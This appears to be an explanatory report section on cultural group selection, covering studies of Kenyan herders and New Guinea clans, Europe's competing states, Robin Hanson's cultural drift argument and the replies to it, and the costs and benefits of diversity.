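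Carla Handley and Sarah Mathew tested part of the theory that human cooperation results from competition between cultural groups, studying four herding peoples in Kenya. According to Arizona State University's *Is human cooperativity an outcome of competition between cultural groups?* (2020), their results confirmed the theory's predictions. About 10% to 20% of the variation in people's beliefs and norms was between groups, compared with under 1% of genetic variation, so selection between groups could act on cultural differences. People were also more willing to cooperate with groups whose culture resembled their own. These results show that the theory's starting conditions exist, but not that the groups with better norms grew.

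Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995), in *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, used anthropologists' accounts of wars between small groups in New Guinea to estimate how fast selection between groups could work. Between about 2% and 31% of groups died out in each generation, depending on the region. Most of their members survived and scattered, joining other groups and taking on their customs. Soltis and colleagues estimated that a single useful norm would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread this way.

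A simple calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose 10% of the groups without a norm break up in each generation, groups with it never do, and the surviving groups divide to fill the empty land. The ratio of groups with the norm to groups without it then grows by a factor of 1/0.9 each generation. The norm takes about 42 generations, or more than 1,000 years, to spread from 10% of groups to 90%. If it only halves the risk of breaking up, this takes about 2,000 years.

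Slow selection of this kind cannot explain changes that took a century, such as the spread of parliaments or the decline in family size. It also casts doubt on the idea that lasting customs must be useful, since a group may keep a harmful one for many generations before it matters. Copying can work much faster, but people have to be able to tell which customs made a neighbour successful. A village that admires its neighbour's dry fields might copy the neighbour's songs but not its rule about the dyke.

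Modern firms go bankrupt far more often than New Guinea clans dispersed. In *The origins of human prosociality*, Francois, Fujiwara and van Ypersele (2018) asked whether competition between firms makes people more trusting. They found that people whose firms faced more competition were more trusting, and that trust rose in American states where competition increased and among people who moved to more competitive industries.

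They also ran an experiment with a common pot like Gürerk's. In one version, a group received its earnings only if it contributed as much as a rival group. Contributions in this version were higher in every round than in the ordinary version and did not decline. Afterwards, the participants reported more trust in people generally.

Four kinds of evidence agree, which makes the link fairly convincing. But a worker can learn to rely on her colleagues because the firm might otherwise fail, even if no firm does. The results are therefore better evidence that competition between groups encourages cooperation within them than that cooperative groups replace others. The firms also all had the same goal, profit, whereas this report concerns groups with different goals.

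Cooperation within a group need not benefit outsiders. A custom can spread because it helps a group share food in a famine or because it helps the group raid its neighbours. Both customs help the group grow, and competition between groups does not favour the one that a neutral observer would prefer.

### Europe's rival states

Mill thought Europe owed its progress to the many different paths its people and nations took, and historians have since developed this idea in detail. Eric Jones in 1981, Joel Mokyr in 2016 and Walter Scheidel in 2019 all argued that Europe's division into competing states was important to its economic rise, and contrasted it with China's long periods under one emperor.

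Christopher Columbus is the usual example of someone who benefited from competition between states. The king of Portugal turned him down, and he spent years looking for another sponsor before Spain's monarchs agreed. Under a single emperor, he would have had nobody else to ask. China's emperors ended their great voyages in the fifteenth century, and no rival Chinese ruler continued them. When Louis XIV outlawed Protestantism in France in 1685, perhaps 200,000 people left, and many of them took their skills to England, the Netherlands and Prussia.

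Mokyr added that political division would have done much less good if scholars across Europe had not shared their ideas. They wrote to one another, often in Latin, and read each other's books even when their rulers were at war. A thinker could flee from one king to another's territory and still reach readers in both. In the terms of Mill's argument, these scholars copied from the variety that the separate states supplied.

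*The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2023) tests Jared Diamond's suggestion that Europe was divided because its mountains and seas kept any one state from conquering the rest. Its computer model splits the land into small cells, each of which starts as an independent state. Neighbours fight, and the winners absorb the losers. A state with more good farmland is more likely to win its next war, so large states tend to get larger, but mountains and seas make conquest harder.

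In the model, China usually unifies and Europe stays divided. Terrain alone is enough to produce this result, and so are differences in farmland alone, because northern China has a large, highly productive core from which one state can conquer the rest. The model therefore does not show which of the two operated in history.

The model also explains only why Europe stayed divided, so the claim that division caused growth needs separate evidence. It does weaken the objection that Europe stayed divided because it was becoming rich. But coasts and rivers also make trade cheap, so the terrain that kept states apart could have helped growth directly.

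Europe's political division did terrible harm. The great powers were at war with one another in more than nine out of every ten years between 1500 and 1700. The Thirty Years' War, from 1618 to 1648, may have killed a fifth or more of the people in the German lands. Wars and war debts took up most of what governments spent, much as the rivals in Tullock's contest use up most of their prize. Some of the money produced better ships and guns, which Europeans used to conquer people on other continents, so Europe's growth alone leaves out some of the people harmed.

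A single empire did not guarantee peace either. The Taiping Rebellion, a civil war in China from 1850 to 1864, killed about 20 million people, and possibly more. A fair comparison should weigh frequent wars between states against rarer disasters within a single empire.

The argument's greatest difficulty is that it rests on very few cases. Europe and China differ in religion, law, family customs, coal deposits and access to the Americas as well as in the number of their states, and nobody can rerun history with only one of these changed. India was divided for most of its past and did not industrialise first. Europe had been divided for some 1,300 years before the Industrial Revolution, so division alone cannot have been enough, although it may have helped once other conditions were in place. The growth also began in Britain, and may owe more to something particular to that country than to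 anything Europe had in common.

Rival rulers mostly shared the same goals of territory, revenue and glory. Success depended on military strength, so states learned to raise taxes and equip armies. Dissenters gained freedom largely as a by-product, since princes took in refugees for their skills. This suggests that rivalry between states can protect different ways of living even when no ruler intends it, as long as people can cross the border.

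### Hanson's argument that selection has weakened

The economist Robin Hanson thinks the world has nearly lost this kind of competition and is heading for trouble as a result. His *Our Big Oops* compares a culture to a car. A driver can stay on a winding road at low speed, but will eventually leave it if the car goes faster, the road gets rougher and the steering gets looser.

On his account, conditions were safe three hundred years ago. There were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and both they and their surroundings changed slowly. War, famine and disease often destroyed a culture that had adopted harmful customs, and its neighbours took over the land.

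Since then, peasant cultures have merged into a few hundred national ones and then, Hanson argues, into a single culture shared by the world's elites. Because of peace, wealth and medicine, cultures hardly ever die. The world economy doubles in less than twenty years, so customs have to adapt faster. People admire activists who change the culture for reasons that have little to do with whether it will last.

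A small model shows the combined effect of fewer collapses and more harmful norms. Suppose that in each generation 5% of healthy cultures pick up a harmful norm, while 20% of harmed cultures collapse and are replaced by healthy neighbours. In the long run, 20% of cultures are harmed. If peace cuts the collapse rate to 1%, that share rises to 83%. If activists then double the rate at which harmful norms appear, it rises to 91%. If only one culture remained and it became harmed, there would be no healthy neighbour to replace it.

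Hanson worries about norms that nobody can change alone, such as how long people stay in education or when they marry. He thinks falling birth rates are the clearest sign that these norms have gone wrong, and he suspects that rising mental illness and excessive regulation are signs too. He does not have the same worry about technology and business practice, which are improving faster than ever because firms and inventors still try many things and drop the failures.

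If present trends continue, he expects the world's population to peak and decline, and innovation to stop. Insular religious groups with large families, such as the Amish in America and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews), would then take over within a few centuries. He compares them to the early Christians, who grew at a similar rate for three centuries and came to dominate the Roman Empire.

The forecast, which Hanson calls a straightforward projection, is very sensitive to the doubling time. There are about 400,000 Amish. If they doubled every twenty years for 300 years, they would number about 13 billion, but if they doubled every thirty years, they would number about 400 million. For the forecast to hold, they would also have to keep their large families and separate way of life after running out of cheap farmland. A group that large might split, with some branches becoming more like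 the people around them.

### Replies to Hanson

*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a post about one of Hanson's talks, objects that his own theory gives him no reason to complain if the Amish replace liberal societies, because that would be selection between cultures working as it should. It argues that the outcomes he says he fears, such as a loss of liberty and a long halt to innovation, are bad only by the standards of the losing culture.

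Hanson replied that people value things about their culture that a very different one would discard, so they should want theirs to last. In the same way, he said, Romans who loved the old culture had reason to resist the Christian takeover. He added that the fall of a worldwide culture would probably do widespread damage. *Our Big Oops* argues that whatever people want for their distant descendants, they need to have some.

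The reply shows that a group must survive to pursue its other goals, but not that the goals that survive are better. Selection by births favors large families and keeping children in the faith, and selection by war favors strong armies. A society could succeed at either while treating half its members as property. Anyone who relies on cultural selection to find good values is therefore letting circumstances decide what counts as success, much as a school can grow because it is in a pleasant suburb rather than because it teaches well.

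Different measures of success can also rank groups differently. Millions of people move to rich, liberal countries and few move the other way, so these countries do very well on where people want to live but badly on births. The Amish, by contrast, attract few outsiders but grow because they have many children, most of whom stay. The theory does not specify which measure should count.

Another reply is that something is going wrong, but that it is probably not drift. Random drift should carry different cultures in different directions, but birth rates have fallen nearly everywhere that people have become richer and better educated. This looks more like people acting in their own interest at the expense of the group's. Suppose raising a child costs a couple 300 and is worth 250 to them, and the child will later pay 100 towards other people's pensions. The couple decides against having the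 child, although everyone together would gain 50. If taxpayers paid the couple 60 to have the child, the couple would gain 10 and the taxpayers 40.

Hanson partly allows for this, saying that drift can be predictable because people whose culture no longer restrains them slide back towards natural laziness, selfishness and concern for the present. The cause still matters for the remedy, because a common rule or a subsidy might fix a conflict between individual and group interests without bringing back competition between cultures, but if norms change at random, nobody would know which one to subsidise.

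Some also doubt Hanson's forecast for innovation. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, written after an interview with him, accepts much of his diagnosis but points out that he relies on economic models in which ideas depend on the number of people. Charles Jones, who wrote a leading paper of this kind, said that its results were not a forecast. Boyd and Richerson think universities and research laboratories have made progress less dependent on population than when villagers improved tools by chance. Hanson thinks Boyd has overlooked the economic research. He accepts that cheap human-level AI could keep innovation going, but he doubted that it would arrive in time. AI's progress by late 2026 has made that doubt much harder to defend.

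Hanson says that splitting the world into many small, insular groups would help with cultural drift, but would be hard to enforce and would slow innovation. Reviving poverty, war and disease might also help, but would obviously cause severe suffering. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* also discusses milder ideas and the problems with each. Children from unusual communities tend to join the mainstream unless the community is very closed, most people dislike closed communities, and governments that tried to engineer their national cultures have often done terrible harm.

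Bostrom feared that too much competition would wear away music and leisure, and Hanson fears that bad norms about family life persist when there is too little of it. Both could be right, but neither can say how much competition would be enough, because nobody has measured how quickly norms go wrong or how often selection corrects them.

### What diversity costs

Hanson remarks that insular groups would slow innovation, which points to a conflict in competition between groups with different goals. Groups have to differ to have anything to teach one another, but the more they differ, the harder it is for them to learn from one another. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call this the paradox of diversity.

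Their model describes how a group divides up knowledge. Suppose a town needs four skills and has four people, each with a year to study. If each person learns one skill, each gets a full year's training in it, but no two people share any knowledge. If everyone learns all four, they understand each other perfectly, but each has only three months' training in each skill. If each learns two, they have six months in each, and every skill is familiar to two people. The best arrangement depends on how much the work requires them to cooperate. A small town needs a doctor who can treat nearly anything, while New York can support one who treats only part of the kidney, because other specialists cover the rest.

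The evidence on diversity is mixed. Countries whose people were born in many different places tend to grow faster, but countries divided by language or ethnicity tend to grow more slowly. After a 1924 law kept most Southern and Eastern Europeans out of the United States, American scientific innovation declined. In one laboratory experiment, researchers let small "firms" develop their own private vocabularies and then merged them in pairs, and the merged firms performed worse. A review of many studies of teams found more creativity where members differed in personality, values and attitudes, but no benefit from differences in nationality or ethnicity.

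That last result is encouraging for groups with different goals, but the teams in such studies usually have a shared task. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues warn that people stop exchanging ideas when they lack common goals as well as a common language. An exam teacher and a trades teacher can help each other with a noisy class because both want it quiet, but they have less to offer each other on what the pupils should learn.

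A varied population also performs worse than it could in the short run, because some of its members are bound to be doing the wrong thing for present conditions. Research on companies in 18 industries found that those with a strong, uniform culture did well in stable markets, but that more flexible and diverse companies outperformed them in volatile ones. Diversity therefore helps protect a population against change, but the people following the less successful approaches bear the losses. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that the winners should share their gains, for example through taxes and safety nets, so that people can afford to try something that may fail.

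Strict enforcement of a norm can widen the differences between people. Moti Michaeli and Daniel Spiro studied what happens when a society punishes small departures from a norm almost as harshly as large ones. If missing one religious service brings nearly the same disgrace as missing them all, someone who is going to miss one may as well miss the rest. People with mild doubts therefore conform, while people with strong doubts stop following the norm altogether. Survey data from many countries fit this prediction: in countries with stricter religious norms, more people either followed the rules fully or ignored them. A society that tolerates small differences may therefore avoid splitting into hostile camps.

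How the differences are distributed also matters. Civil conflict seems most likely when a country has a few large groups, each of which could hope to win. There is less to fight about when nearly everyone belongs to one group, and when there are many small groups, none is strong enough to dominate. But mixing people more thoroughly can cause problems too. *Why cultural distance can promote*, a 2024 model, finds that variety within a group can stop a helpful custom from spreading by making it harder for cooperative people to meet one another, though variety helps in other kinds of interaction.

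Scarcity can lead competitors to sabotage each other. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues give the example of a new pizza shop. In a growing town, a rival sees from the shop's success that people want pizza and tries to make a better one. In a shrinking town, every customer the shop gains is one the rival loses, and the rival may find it easier to post bad reviews than to make better pizza. In some experiments, participants could pay to destroy part of another person's money without gaining anything themselves, and they did so more often in places where resources were scarcer. Groups that have lived together peacefully for decades may therefore turn on one another in a long recession, even if none of them has changed its goals.
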